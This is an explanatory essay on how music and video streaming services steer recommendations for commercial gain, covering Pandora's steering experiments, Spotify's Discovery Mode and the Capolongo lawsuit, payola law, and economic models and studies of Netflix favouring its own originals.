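The percentages are relative to how often each company's songs normally played, so the share of all listening that shifted was smaller. Universal normally supplied 34% of Pandora's plays, and a 30% cut reduced that to about 24%. This drop of about 10 percentage points is almost exactly the shift of 0.10 in the worked example above. Sony's and Warner's experiments shifted less listening because both companies had smaller shares.

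In *Steering Experiments*, an appendix to his testimony, Shapiro expected the effects to be small. If Pandora had already found the mix of music that kept people listening longest, a small change to that mix in any direction would reduce listening very little, because listening time is nearly flat around its maximum. The first bit of steering in the model loses almost no listening for the same reason. This suggests that the better a recommender is at pleasing its audience, the less listening it loses by moving slightly away from what they like best.

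The dollar figures in his analysis are confidential, but a hypothetical example shows why he concluded that steering would be profitable. A service has a million plays. It pays $0.0017 for each, the rate the Board later set for free services in 2016, and earns $0.003 from adverts on each. A label with 20% of the plays offers a 10% discount on all of them in return for 30% more plays. Listening falls by 0.26%, the largest drop in any of the tests that steered towards a label.

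- The service loses about $7.80 in advertising but avoids $4.40 in royalties on the missing plays, a net loss of $3.40.
- The discount saves it about $44, or 13 times as much.
- The label's income rises from $340 to about $397, and its rivals' income falls by about $105.

The rivals would then have a strong incentive to offer the same discount. If they all did, nobody would gain plays and the service would pay 10% less for everything.

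Pandora wanted lower royalties, and showing that its listeners didn't mind steering helped its case. But the random assignment makes the measurements hard to dismiss, and the company was interested in the question before the dispute. McBride says Pandora ran very similar tests between the summer of 2013 and January 2014, when managers were deciding whether to license music directly from labels.

The tests may overstate how much listening a careful service would lose, because Pandora used one crude adjustment for every station and listener. McBride suggests gentler methods, such as cutting a company's album tracks but not its lead singles, or leaving its songs alone on a station built around one of its stars. He also mentions steering more for people who use Pandora less often. In the formula for ranking titles, a service could vary *w* by listener and set it highest for the people least likely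 to notice or to leave.

However, hours of listening are a weak measure of what listeners lost. Someone with the radio on at work might keep it on all day and like the songs a little less. The tests were also short, at three months. Shapiro found no sign that the effect of steering 15% towards a major grew over time, but at 30% listening kept falling. He estimated that it would level off after three months, but the tests were too short to confirm this. The majors also have enormous catalogues, so Pandora could usually replace a Sony ballad with a similar one from Warner. The results would probably be worse for a service that had to replace a listener's favourite singer.

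### Which labels Spotify's editors favour

If Spotify divided a single pool of money among labels strictly by plays, it would save nothing by playing one label's song instead of another's. It has a financial incentive to favour some tracks only when their plays cost it less than others. Bourreau and Gaudin cite leaked contracts, including one between Spotify and Sony from 2011, as evidence that services may pay per play. Outsiders rarely see current contracts, so one way to look for favouritism is to examine which tracks Spotify promotes.

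In *Playlisting Favorites* (2021), Luis Aguiar, Joel Waldfogel and Sarah Waldfogel tested for bias in New Music Friday, a playlist on which Spotify's editors rank new releases, by comparing the later success of songs ranked equally. Suppose two songs both appear at number ten, and the one from a major label goes on to get 100,000 plays while the one from an independent label gets 80,000. If that happens consistently, the editors are ranking independent songs higher than their later success justifies. The researchers found that the rankings favoured independent labels in this way.

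This counts against the common suspicion that Spotify favours the majors, at least on that playlist. It would also make sense if Spotify were trying to depend less on three powerful suppliers. *Not as Good as It Used to Be* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2024) describes later work by Aguiar and colleagues on that possibility, in which a platform uses its playlists to get better licensing terms from the majors. But editors who enjoy finding unfamiliar music would produce the same tilt without considering royalties. Total plays also don't show how well a song suited the people who heard it, so a song that a smaller audience loved would look overranked.

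### Discovery Mode

Spotify's Discovery Mode explicitly links royalties to promotion. A label or artist selects a song and accepts a lower royalty on some of its plays, and Spotify's recommender takes the selection into account in certain parts of the app. Gambato and Sandrini quote a description saying that Spotify "charges a commission on streams of that song" where Discovery Mode is active, but not on the song's other plays. Spotify says the selection is one of many signals its system considers, and it does not guarantee extra plays.

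At the widely reported commission of 30%, a song that was earning $100 from those parts of the app would earn $70 for the same number of plays, so it would need about 43% more plays there to break even. It would need fewer if new listeners also played the song elsewhere at the full rate. As with Pandora's discount, the benefit to each label depends on others staying out. Because listeners' time is limited, if every label selected all its songs, each would get roughly as many plays as before and earn less from them.

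The scheme could help listeners in some cases. A label loses money by selecting a song that people skip, so it has a reason to choose songs it expects to do well, and it may know something that Spotify's data do not yet show. Its choice would be most useful for a new artist with few plays, since a recommender has little other evidence. The argument is weaker for an established song, because Spotify already has plenty of evidence about who likes it and the label mainly contributes the discount.

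Discovery Mode gives some songs a higher commercial value in the formula for ranking titles, so the label's offer affects the score. This is a documented form of commercial steering, but the size of the boost is unknown. If the boost only affects the choice between songs a listener would like about equally, Pandora's results suggest she would hardly notice. Spotify could measure the effect on listeners by switching the boost off for a random group, as in the test suggested above for Netflix.

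Gambato and Sandrini mention Discovery Mode as the most overt sign that a platform can influence what people hear, but the labels in their own model do not bid for prominence. Instead, one label has better music, meaning that all listeners would prefer it at equal prices, and charges more for it. The service responds by recommending more of the cheaper, worse music. This reduces its costs directly and also weakens demand for the better label, which then has to lower its price.

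If nothing stopped a service from diverting plays to tracks with lower royalties, labels would have no reason to invest in making better music. The label with the better music has some protection because it can also sell directly to listeners. If the service diverts too many of its plays, the label can withdraw, and in the model nobody subscribes to a service that carries only one of the two labels. That threat is weaker when many listeners would never have heard of the label without the service. An unknown artist who relies on Spotify to be discovered would have to put up with far more diversion than a famous artist, who could leave and keep loyal fans.

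The amount of steering in this model also varies by listener. People who like a balance of both labels gain most from the service and tolerate the largest bias, while those who strongly prefer one label get recommendations closer to what they want because they could buy that label's music instead. When the gap in quality is large enough, even listeners with mixed tastes become less willing to accept the worse music. Gambato and Sandrini acknowledge that differences in quality are generally less evident in music than differences in taste. Their result is therefore easiest to apply where tracks can substitute for each other and differ mainly in price.

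### Commissioned tracks

The journalist Liz Pelly reported in her book *Mood Machine* (2025) that Spotify had an internal programme, Perfect Fit Content, for adding inexpensive background music to playlists for activities such as studying, relaxing and sleeping. Production companies commissioned the tracks from musicians and supplied them to Spotify on terms that cost it less than ordinary music. The tracks often appeared under invented artist names.

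The first model shows why services would most want to steer listeners on such playlists. Someone who puts on quiet piano music to fall asleep probably has a low *t*, because one pianist will do about as well as another. If *t* falls from 1 to 0.2 and the royalties stay at 0.5 and 0.3, the profitable shift rises from 0.10 to 0.50, so half of her listening would move to the cheaper supplier.

When Spotify removes a pianist's track from a background playlist, a sleeping listener may lose very little, but the pianist loses the income. Some listeners lose too, because people do discover musicians through these playlists, and they can't follow the pianist credited on a track if that pianist is fictitious.

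Spotify has denied related accusations. When reports of fake artists spread in 2017, the company said it had never created any and that it paid royalties on every track in its playlists. *Spotify is finally taking steps to address its AI slop and clone problem*, a 2025 article, covers a similar rumour that Spotify was adding AI-generated songs to playlists to avoid paying artists. Spotify's Sam Duboff called this "categorically and absolutely false" and said the company does not create any music, with or without AI. Neither reply contradicts Pelly's account, in which other companies make the tracks and Spotify pays a lower rate for them.

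Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI-generated* (2026) reports, however, that Spotify's current policy is to keep songs by artists it labels "AI Personas" out of suggested playlists unless listeners opt in. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) explains that the label concerns who the artist is, not how they made the music.

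### Capolongo v. Spotify

In November 2025, Spotify subscriber Genevieve Capolongo sued the company in federal court in New York. Her complaint, *Capolongo v. Spotify USA Inc* (2025), describes people who trusted that Spotify's recommendations reflected their preferences and not "hidden commercial influence". She said she had long preferred music outside the mainstream but kept getting major-label artists such as Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in 'payola' lawsuit*, she called Discovery Mode a modern form of payola, the practice of secretly paying for airplay. She sought to represent Spotify users nationwide and asked the court to make the company disclose when commercial considerations affect its recommendations.

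Her experience by itself would be weak evidence of payment, because a recommender with popularity bias would also give a fan of obscure music too much Drake, even if nobody had paid for it. Her lawyers would have needed Spotify's internal records to distinguish paid promotion from popularity bias, and the case never reached that stage.

In January 2026, Spotify asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator decides in place of a judge and jury. Koeltl (2026) granted the request on 30 April in *Capolongo v. Spotify USA Inc*. The judge found that Capolongo had accepted an arbitration clause when she created her account in 2021, and again in September 2025 by continuing to use and pay for Spotify after it notified her of new terms. Those terms also barred her from suing on behalf of other people, so the judge dismissed her class claims permanently.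 Her individual case is on hold until the arbitration ends. The judge did not rule on whether Spotify had misled anyone.

Capolongo objected that filing for arbitration would cost her $215, while her losses were between $5 and $21. Judge Koeltl replied that the court's filing fee was higher, at $405, and that the arbitrator could make the losing side pay the costs. But even if she got the fee back whenever she won, she would need at least a 91% chance of winning $21 to justify risking $215. Koeltl acknowledged the problem, but wrote that her real complaint was that she had too little at stake to make suing alone worthwhile, and that this was an objection to a Supreme Court decision that lets companies rule out class actions.

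Even if Capolongo won in arbitration, she could not obtain the general disclosure she had asked for, because Spotify's terms bar the arbitrator from ordering anything that benefits people outside the case. The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design* argues that the arbitration system may matter more than the original allegation, because Spotify designed it to handle challenges to its own conduct and a court has now upheld it. Subscribers could reject changes to the arbitration clause by email, but this would probably not have got Capolongo into court, because earlier versions of the terms already required arbitration.

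### Payola

Record companies have long paid for plays because plays sell music. McBride describes decades of attempts by labels to influence what radio stations play. To measure the effect on sales, Pandora stopped playing certain songs in randomly chosen parts of the United States and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. Playing music raised its sales by about 2.3% if it was new to Pandora and 2.7% if it was older. On Spotify, labels earn most of their income from the plays themselves, so a label that accepts a lower royalty rate does so partly to earn more from later plays.

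US federal law allows a radio station to accept payment for playing a song if it tells its audience about the payment. Payola is the practice of taking such payments without disclosing them. These rules apply to broadcasters, which use public airwaves under government licences. Spotify is not a broadcaster, so even if Discovery Mode works just like payola, that would not by itself mean the company had broken the rules.

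Spotify's Discovery Mode also differs from paying for radio airplay in how labels pay and how the payment can be disclosed. American radio stations pay songwriters but owe nothing to the owners of a recording, so a label could not offer a station a lower royalty and had to pay it in cash or favours. With Discovery Mode, the label accepts a lower royalty and Spotify keeps the difference. A station plays the same song to everyone, so it can disclose a sponsor with one announcement. Spotify chooses a different sequence for each listener and might have played her a discounted song anyway. A general notice that commercial terms can affect recommendations would not tell her whether they affected that song.

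Regulators who want to act therefore have to rely on broader laws against deceiving consumers. On 22 April 2026, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced an investigation into Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music (Digital Policy Alert, *Attorney General announced investigation into Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music*). He wants to know whether they have "undisclosed financial arrangements" that improve an artist's visibility or ranking (quoted in Complete Music Update, *Music streaming services targeted as Texas Attorney General launches payola investigation*).

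The law firm Benesch notes that the authorities may not have to prove that a service meant to deceive anyone, or that listeners relied on what it told them. They would still have to show that the services left out something material, and a company could answer that it describes its promotional tools publicly. Unlike Capolongo, Texas never agreed to Spotify's terms of use, so the arbitration clause does not bind the state, and it can demand the internal records that she had no chance to see.

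## How video services favour their own productions

Pandora paid for every play, so it could save money by replacing one label's songs with another's. Netflix licenses films and series "for a fixed fee and specific windows of availability", according to an annual report quoted in *Dynamic Recommendation Bias* (Drugov and Jeon, 2026). Steering viewers from a licensed sitcom to an original would therefore save no money, and some viewers would enjoy the original less. Yet Netflix has a reputation for promoting its originals heavily.

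Fixed licence fees suit both the streaming service and the studio that supplies it. Charging by the play would encourage the service to steer viewers towards its own productions, which lowers what subscribers will pay and leaves less money for the two companies to share. Drugov and Jeon show that if the companies deal with each other only once, the most profitable outcome involves no bias in recommendations. They attribute the service's favouring of its own productions to the need to renegotiate when licences expire.

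### A stronger position in the next negotiation

In Drugov and Jeon's model, a service has an in-house series and licenses another from a studio. Each subscriber's taste is a position on a line from 0 to 1, with the in-house series at 0 and the licensed one at 1, and she enjoys a series more the closer it is to her. The service can work out her position from its data, but she doesn't know it, so she treats the recommendation as a clue to her taste.

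In each of two periods, the companies agree a fee, the service sets its price, people subscribe, and the service then recommends a series to each subscriber. A recommendation in the first period comes too late to affect that period's income, but it can change what people will pay in the second.

The two companies split whatever the licence adds to the service's revenue. The service's share of that gain is its bargaining power, *α*, so its profit in the second period is

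**profit = *α* × revenue with both series + (1 − *α*) × revenue with the in-house series alone**

The last term matters even if the service never loses the licence, because it is what the service would earn if talks with the studio failed. The more the service could earn from its in-house series alone, the less the studio can charge for the licence.

The two terms can conflict, as in this example with invented prices. Subscribers' tastes range from 0, where the in-house series sits, to 1, where the licensed series sits. A subscriber would pay $12 for the in-house series or $14 for the licensed one, minus $10 times the distance between her taste and that series. The in-house series is therefore the better match for the 40% of subscribers between 0 and 0.4. If subscribers expect honest recommendations, someone who is recommended the in-house series concludes that her taste is in that range.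 If she were recommended the licensed series instead, she would conclude that her taste is between 0.4 and 1.

- She would now pay $10 for the in-house series alone instead of $5, which helps the service in its talks with the studio.
- She would pay $10 for a service with both series instead of $11, because she now believes that the weaker series is the one for her.

When *α* is 0.7, steering one more person to the in-house series is worth 0.3 × $5 − 0.7 × $1, or 80 cents, to the service. When *α* is 0.9, it loses the service 40 cents, so the service does better by steering people to the studio's series.

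Subscribers in the model know about this incentive and trust the recommendations less because of it, which limits the bias. If *m* is the share of people best matched to the in-house series, the bias *b* is

***b* = *m*(1 − 2*α*(1 − *m*)) / (2*α* − 1)** when it favours the in-house series

***b* = (1 − *m*)(1 − 2*α*(1 − *m*))** when it favours the licensed series

When *m* is 0.4 and *α* is 0.7, *b* is 0.16, so the service recommends its own series to 56% of subscribers instead of 40%. At 56%, the $1 loss in the example has grown to about $2.14. The service gains nothing by steering more subscribers to its series, because 0.7 × $2.14 is about equal to 0.3 × $5. When *α* is 0.9, *b* is −0.048, and the service recommends its series to only 35.2% of subscribers.

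| Service's bargaining power | Bias towards the in-house series | Subscribers who get it as their recommendation | Do they follow the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.56 | 96% | No |
| 0.7 | +0.16 | 56% | Yes |
| 0.83 | 0 | 40% | Yes |
| 0.9 | −0.048 | 35.2% | Yes |
| 1 | −0.12 | 28% | Yes |

People follow a recommendation of the in-house series only if the bias is no larger than *m*. When *m* is 0.4, the service's bargaining power must be at least 1/(2 − 0.4), or 0.625. If its bargaining power is 0.7, someone who is recommended the in-house series expects it to be worth $9.20 to her and the licensed one $6.80, so she follows the recommendation. If it is 0.6, nearly everyone gets the same recommendation, so they learn almost nothing from it and choose the licensed series, which is better on average. When the bias favours the licensed series, people always follow the recommendation,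 again because that series is better on average.

A service with strong bargaining power over studios has less reason to build up its own productions at the expense of licensed ones, because it gets most of the benefit when subscribers value the whole catalogue. This runs against a common intuition about powerful companies. Better in-house productions, however, give the service more reason to favour them. If the in-house series suited 60% of people instead of 40%, a service with a bargaining power of 0.9 would recommend it to 81%. The model therefore predicts that as Netflix's originals improve, Netflix will recommend them more often because they are better, and also more often than their quality justifies.

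With *α* at 0.7, the 16% of subscribers who get the wrong recommendation lose $1.60 each on average. Everyone expects some bias, so the service has to charge about 26 cents less in the first period, and both companies earn less. The service would be better off if it could credibly promise unbiased recommendations, but subscribers cannot see the bias and would have no reason to believe the promise.

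Subscribers in the model learn about their tastes only from the recommendation, whereas real viewers also learn from watching, for example by sitting through a dull original. The service in the model can also vary each person's price according to what it recommended to them, unlike Netflix, which has standard plans.

The studio also has no other buyer. Yuan (2025) writes that exclusive contracts in video streaming often come from competitive negotiations in which companies offer good terms to win the rights. A fixed offer from a rival service would make Netflix pay more but would not change its reasons for steering viewers. If becoming a hit on Netflix made a series more valuable to rivals, however, promoting it would make it more expensive to renew, which would give Netflix another reason to promote its own series instead.

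Drugov and Jeon's model shows that a play of an original can have extra commercial value even under fixed fees. They do not estimate any real company's bargaining power, and the model cannot show whether Netflix favours originals or licensed titles overall.

### How biased recommendations affect investment

A service that makes its own titles can also influence how much other companies spend on theirs. Aridor and Goncalves (2022) model this in *Recommenders' Originals* with one service and one independent studio. Each makes a title, and spending more makes it more likely to be good. Subscribers know how much each company spent, but only the service knows which titles are good. Subscribers follow its recommendation as long as doing so is no worse for them than choosing for themselves.

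Suppose the studio's title has a 60% chance of being good and the service's has a 40% chance. A subscriber who ignored recommendations would pick the studio's title and get a good one 60% of the time. Honest recommendations would raise that to 76%, because she would miss out only when both titles were bad. In the version of the model in Aridor's doctoral thesis, *The Social Network Mixtape* (2022), the service does best by misleading her some of the time. It recommends its own title whenever that title is at least as good as the studio's, and in 44% of the cases when it is worse. The service's title then gets 80% of the viewing, and the subscriber has a 60% chance of a good title, the same as if she ignored the recommendations.

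In this model, the studio's income from the service depends on its share of viewing. Whether it responds to the bias by spending less or more depends on what it can earn elsewhere, for instance in cinemas. Aridor's formulas give these results when the revenue parameter for the service is 0.5:

| Studio's revenue parameter outside the service | Chance its title is good if the service produces nothing | Chance if the service also produces |
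|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45% | 32% |
| 1 | 75% | 80% |

A studio that earns little outside the streaming service cuts its spending, because much of any extra audience would go to the service's own title. If nearly all the studio's income comes from the service, the service may outspend it and take all the viewing. A studio with more outside income can afford to make a much better title, which limits how far the service can credibly steer viewers away from it.

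A rule requiring honest recommendations would not always help subscribers. It would give them better advice but weaken the pressure on both companies to spend money on quality. Aridor and Goncalves find that such a rule benefits consumers if the service's potential revenue is large enough, and otherwise causes them significant losses.

In the model, the platform divides subscription revenue according to viewing, which is closer to how Spotify pays labels than to how Netflix pays studios. A studio paid a fixed fee loses no income this year if Netflix puts its series at the bottom of the page. The loss would come at renewal, when Netflix could point to the low viewing figures and offer less.

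### What happens when licensed series leave

Netflix still relied heavily on licensed titles while it was building up its own productions, so it had good reason to worry about renewing those licences. Fortune's *Netflix original content has grown by 88 this year* (2018) reported that about 85% of the company's content spending went to originals, while a research firm estimated that licensed titles accounted for more than 80% of streams. Plum Research's *Where its Originals strategy is paying off for Netflix* estimated that licensed titles still made up 64% of hours watched in the United States in early 2023.

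In *Dissecting Netflix's Self-Preferencing* (2025), Leung, Qi and Strumpf provide the most direct evidence on whether Netflix favours its originals. They combined weekly records of Netflix's American catalogue from 2016 to 2025 with its official Top 10 lists since 2021, Wikipedia page visits, and viewing data from tens of millions of smart TVs. They found that subscribers were significantly more likely to cancel when a licensed series left the service. When a film left, the effect on cancellations was small and slightly negative.

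The difference between series and films makes sense, because people can take months to finish a series but finish most films in an evening. It also fits the bargaining model, in which a studio can charge a service more for a series if subscribers would pay much less for the service without it. A service worried about this would have more reason to build an audience for its own series than for its own films.

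Smart TV data are an imperfect measure of cancellations, though, because they show whether a television plays Netflix but presumably not whether anyone has stopped paying. Someone who finished a favourite series just before it left might watch less for a while without cancelling.

### Originals in the Top 10

Netflix launched its daily Top 10 lists in 2020. In the first month, 70% of the titles were originals, according to TheWrap's *70% of Netflix's Top 10 Titles Over First Month of Daily Lists*. Stat Significant's *Should You Trust the Netflix Top 10?*, a later analysis of every entry since the launch, puts the share between 60% and 80%.

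Leung and colleagues found that originals, especially series, were substantially more likely to reach the Top 10 than licensed titles that were equally popular by outside measures. Being an original made about as much difference as popularity did. How large an effect that is depends on the change in popularity being compared, since doubling a title's Wikipedia visits would presumably matter more than raising them by a tenth.

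Leung and colleagues also tested whether reaching the Top 10 causes more people to watch a title. They matched titles that entered the list with similar ones that did not, and compared the change in viewing. If a title rose from 100,000 to 150,000 hours after entering, while its match rose from 100,000 to 120,000, they would attribute 30,000 of the extra hours to the list. They found a significant increase, which was larger for originals.

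The list can plausibly have this effect because it also promotes the titles on it. Netflix's Cameron Johnson explained in *See what's popular on Netflix* that Top 10 titles carry a badge wherever they appear on the service, including in search results. A month on the billboard could therefore push an original into the Top 10, and the badge could then bring it viewers who never saw the billboard.

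The main difficulty is that titles enter the Top 10 when their audiences are growing. Two series might have equally large audiences this week, but if people are talking about only one of them, that one is more likely to enter the list and to keep growing even without the badge. Matching on past viewing reduces this problem only if it captures how fast each audience is growing as well as how large it is.

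In a revised version of the paper, Leung, Qi and Strumpf (2026) again report that originals are over-represented and that entering the Top 10 raises viewing. They add that the list has less effect on televisions that have been used to watch a lot of Netflix. They suggest that personalised recommendations replace a general ranking for these viewers, about whom Netflix knows more. But frequent viewers might also have seen more of the listed titles already, or heard about them before they reached the list.

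The new abstract leaves out the results on cancellations, the comparison with the effect of popularity and the larger Top 10 effect for originals. Its conclusion is also more cautious. In 2025, the researchers wrote that Netflix "leverages interface prominence to steer attention" towards its own content, whereas in 2026 they wrote of "evidence of platform gatekeeping". The results that appear in both versions are safer to rely on, although leaving a result out of an abstract does not mean withdrawing it. Neither abstract gives any of the effects as a percentage.

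### Why originals might reach the Top 10 without favouritism

Netflix says that its Top 10 lists rank titles by how much people watch them, and its help page, *Top 10 lists aren't showing*, describes the daily lists as the most-watched titles in each country. Licensed titles are eligible for the weekly lists on the same terms as originals, according to Netflix's *Top 10 Things to Know About Our Weekly Top 10*, and the company hired the accounting firm EY to review its viewing figures. If the lists are accurate, any favouritism towards originals must happen earlier, when Netflix decides what to show people.

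Outside data also suggest that originals have the largest audiences. Digital i's *Netflix's top 10s 2024* estimated viewing from a sample of American homes and found that originals made up six of the ten most-watched films and eight of the ten most-watched series in the third quarter of 2024. *Exploring VoD Services through Data Donations* (Van Es, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used viewing records that 126 Dutch subscribers had requested and shared. The series most widely watched by this group in 2023 were mostly originals, led by the spy thriller *The Night Agent* with 45 viewers.

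Neither source shows why people chose these titles. An accurate count of viewers can't show whether an original drew a large audience because the service promoted it heavily or because people were eager to see it.

Wikipedia visits are an imperfect way to separate these explanations. Most originals are only on Netflix, but a licensed film may also be on other services, on disc or on television. If a licensed film and an original attract equal interest and half of the film's audience watches it elsewhere, the original will have twice the viewing on Netflix. It would then look over-represented in the Top 10 even if Netflix had promoted both equally.

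A title's age also matters, because an original usually reaches Netflix as a new release, with publicity and reviews, while many licensed titles are years old. Someone might look up an old sitcom just to check who was in it, with no plan to watch it. The same number of visits could therefore reflect much more potential viewing for a new title than for an old one.

Using Wikipedia visits to measure popularity could also hide favouritism. If Netflix promotes an original, more people watch it and then look up the cast, which increases its Wikipedia visits. Comparing it only with licensed titles that have as many visits would remove some of the effect of the promotion. The study might therefore overstate or understate self-preferencing.

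The Top 10 creates further differences because its weekly lists count each season of a series separately. If an old sitcom gets nine million views in a week, spread evenly over nine seasons, each season has one million. A new original with two million views for its only season would rank above all of them, though the sitcom had four and a half times as many views in total.

In June 2023, Netflix stopped ranking its weekly Top 10 lists by hours watched and began ranking them by views, which are hours watched divided by a title's running time. If people watch a 22-hour licensed season for 22 million hours and a six-hour original for 12 million, the licensed season ranks higher by hours, but the original ranks higher by views, with two million to one million. If originals tend to have shorter seasons, this change would put more of them in the Top 10 without any change in what Netflix recommended.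 A study that covers both periods needs to account for this.

It is also unclear which titles should count as Netflix's own. *Lucifer*, *The Umbrella Academy* and *Cobra Kai* all carried the Netflix Original label, but What's on Netflix's *What We've Learned from the Netflix Nielsen Viewing Stats* notes that Warner Bros, NBC Universal and Sony produced them. In the bargaining model, the service promotes titles it would still have if talks with the studio failed. If that is Netflix's motive, it should promote series it owns outright more than those it only brands as originals. If it promoted both equally, novelty or a wish to advertise the Netflix name would be a better explanation.

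### Ratings of Top 10 titles

Stat Significant compared user ratings of titles that reached Netflix's Top 10 with ratings of those that didn't, since the Top 10 titles might be worse if Netflix pushed weak originals onto the list. The ratings came from TMDB, an online film and television database. Top 10 series were rated about 1% higher than Netflix's other series, while Top 10 films were rated about 0.5% lower than its other films. Stat Significant attributes the film result to heavy promotion of originals, most of which it considers quite bad.

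These differences are very small. If the average series were rated 7 out of 10, a Top 10 series would be rated about 7.07. The differences might also have little to do with promotion. When Netflix licenses an older film, it has years of evidence about how much people like it, but it has to commission originals before anyone has seen them. Older licensed films may therefore have better ratings even if Netflix recommends everything fairly.

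A popular title also attracts people outside its natural audience, which can lower its average rating. A romantic comedy that only fans of the genre watch might average 7.5, and one that half the country tries might average 6.5, even if the fans like both equally.

Stat Significant found that titles with higher ratings tend to rank lower within Netflix's Top 10. This is partly because acclaimed titles stay on the list for longer, and many of those extra weeks are near the bottom. *KPop Demon Hunters*, for example, was at number nine in its 46th consecutive week. A long stay is therefore a better sign of quality than a high position, but Netflix gives the number of weeks on its Top 10 website and not in the app, where people choose what to watch.

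The most informative test of self-preferencing would compare originals with licensed titles within the Top 10. If Netflix gave its originals extra help, some would make the list despite appealing less to viewers than the licensed titles on it. Comparing the whole list with the rest of the catalogue mixes this effect with every other difference between popular and obscure titles.

### How to test for self-preferencing

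A service can recommend many of its own titles simply because they are good. Even comparing their share of recommendations with their share of the catalogue would not reveal bias, since catalogues include thousands of titles that hardly anyone wants to watch. Top 10 lists can also mislead. According to Plum Research, the ten most-watched titles accounted for only 18.5% of American viewing in early 2023, so originals could fill most of the Top 10 while licensed titles accounted for most of the hours watched.

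*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2024) discusses two better approaches. One is to compare a company's own products with rival products that are alike in every respect that should affect the ranking. If the company's products still rank higher, that is evidence of bias. Leung and colleagues analysed the Top 10 in roughly this way. The weakness of this approach is that the products may differ in some way the researchers did not measure.

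Jürgensmeier and Skiera applied this approach to Amazon, which sells its own goods alongside those of other companies. Because the default seller of a product can change over time, they could compare the same product's visibility under different sellers. If a kettle became easier to find in search results whenever Amazon was the default seller, its quality could not explain the change. After allowing for prices, delivery and other differences, they found an advantage for Amazon in only one of eight samples, where its products were 4.9% more visible. A separate comparison found that Amazon's own-brand products were 46% to 50% less visible than close substitutes from other companies.

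Farronato and colleagues, whose work Jürgensmeier and Skiera review, did find that Amazon ranked its own brands higher for some search terms. The two studies used different products and measures of prominence, so both findings could be right. A case as clean as the kettle example is harder to find for Netflix, because a title rarely changes from licensed to original while everything else stays the same. The closest cases are series that Netflix takes over from another company, but these usually get new episodes and a marketing campaign along with the new label.

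The other approach is to measure what happens after the company recommends something. The finding that Spotify's editors favoured independent labels came from this method. Netflix could compare originals and licensed titles that it had shown in the same position to similar people. If viewers were less likely to finish the originals or give them a thumbs-up, Netflix had probably set a lower standard for recommending them.

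Average ratings can hide a service's preference for its own productions. Suppose Netflix puts a licensed title on the billboard only if it expects viewers to rate it at least 6, but accepts an original at 5. In one month, it features originals that viewers rate 9, 9 and 5, and licensed titles that they rate 6, 7 and 7. The originals have the higher average, at 7.7 against 6.7, even though Netflix held them to a lower standard. To detect the difference in standards, researchers would need to compare the lowest-rated featured titles of each kind, which in this example are an original at 5 and a licensed title at 6.

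Popularity bias could produce a similar pattern if originals had more viewing data, so a sound test also has to compare titles with similar amounts of data. A better test would use the predictions Netflix's own system made before it arranged the page. If an original and a licensed film had equal predicted value and the original consistently got the better position, neither novelty nor popularity could easily explain the difference. Researchers would also have to rule out the effect of policies that apply to both kinds of title, such as giving new releases more space.

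Netflix's *What We Watched*, a twice-yearly report, gives hours and views for far more titles than the Top 10 does. Researchers could use it to study viewing beyond the most popular titles, but it does not record what Netflix recommended. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the report whether a title with few views had little promotion or whether viewers saw it on their homepage and chose not to watch it.

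Regulators can obtain better evidence. Copenhagen Economics' *Self preferencing in digital markets* (2026) describes how the European Commission built its case that Google favoured its own shopping service in search results. The Commission showed that Google had introduced an algorithm that pushed rival shopping sites down the results, that those sites then became much less visible, and that Google's own service almost always appeared at or near the top. The Commission could therefore connect the rivals' loss of visibility to a specific change in the software.

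A similar study of Netflix could look for changes around licence negotiations. In the bargaining model, the service favours its own titles only when another negotiation lies ahead. If that motive is important, licensed series should lose prominence in the months before renewal and recover once Netflix signs a new contract. Netflix might also have a good reason to stop recommending a long series that could soon leave, since viewers would not have time to finish it. Licensed films would help to separate the two explanations, because a viewer can finish one in an evening.

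## How viewers notice promotion and what it does to trust

A subscriber can't reliably tell from her homepage whether Netflix is promoting a title, and unlike a regulator, she can't demand its internal records. If she sees the same original in three rows, or on the billboard for the fourth evening running, she might conclude, perhaps correctly, that Netflix is pushing it. But a recommender that gives no weight to commercial interests can produce all the signs that viewers commonly take for promotion, and those signs may not appear at all when a service does favour its own titles.

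### Repeated titles, odd billboards and loose labels

In *Netflix, une boîte noire dans une boîte noire*, Buranello, Negre and Rouchier (2026) tested how much a user can work out from the homepage alone. Between April and June 2024, they compared a profile with seven years of history, mostly comedies and romantic comedies, with two new profiles. They watched the same films in full on the old profile and a new one, then recorded the rows, titles and billboards that Netflix showed. They spent four days on vampire films, a week on wildlife documentaries and another week on children's animation.

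Few titles appeared more than once on a page. During the vampire test, the old profile's page had 234 places, and six titles appeared twice and two appeared three times. The new profile's page had 228 places, and ten titles appeared twice and one appeared three times. The repeated titles were often popular or recently added. A new original is likely to be both, so viewers would see it repeated more often than an old licensed film even if Netflix ignored who owned it. But subscribers may notice more repetition than these counts show, because the researchers counted across the whole page and most people look only at the first few rows.

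A viewing history can also fill many rows with one kind of title. After the researchers had watched children's animation for a few days, the new profile had animated films in rows such as Comedies, New on Netflix, Only on Netflix and Today's Top Picks for You. Someone who opened that page without knowing this might well have thought that Netflix was running a campaign for children's films.

Billboards are just as hard to interpret. In the documentary week, half of the new profile's billboards showed wildlife documentaries, whatever the time of day. On the old profile, three-quarters of the evening billboards showed something other than a documentary. Those billboards had little to do with that week's viewing, but they may have matched what the profile had been used to watch over the previous seven years. On a shared profile, a billboard that seems irrelevant to one person may suit someone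 else in the household.

These percentages come from a handful of visits to a few profiles, and Netflix has since redesigned its television homepage. When a newly released documentary appeared on the billboard, the researchers could not tell whether Netflix had chosen it because of their viewing or because it was new, so they counted such titles separately.

A service can favor its own titles even when its billboard fits a viewer's taste. Suppose Netflix has an original wildlife series and a licensed one that a wildlife fan would enjoy slightly more. If Netflix always shows her the original, she has no reason to suspect anything, because the series fits her taste. Viewers are most likely to notice steering when it crosses genres, but a service loses least by steering between titles they would enjoy almost equally.

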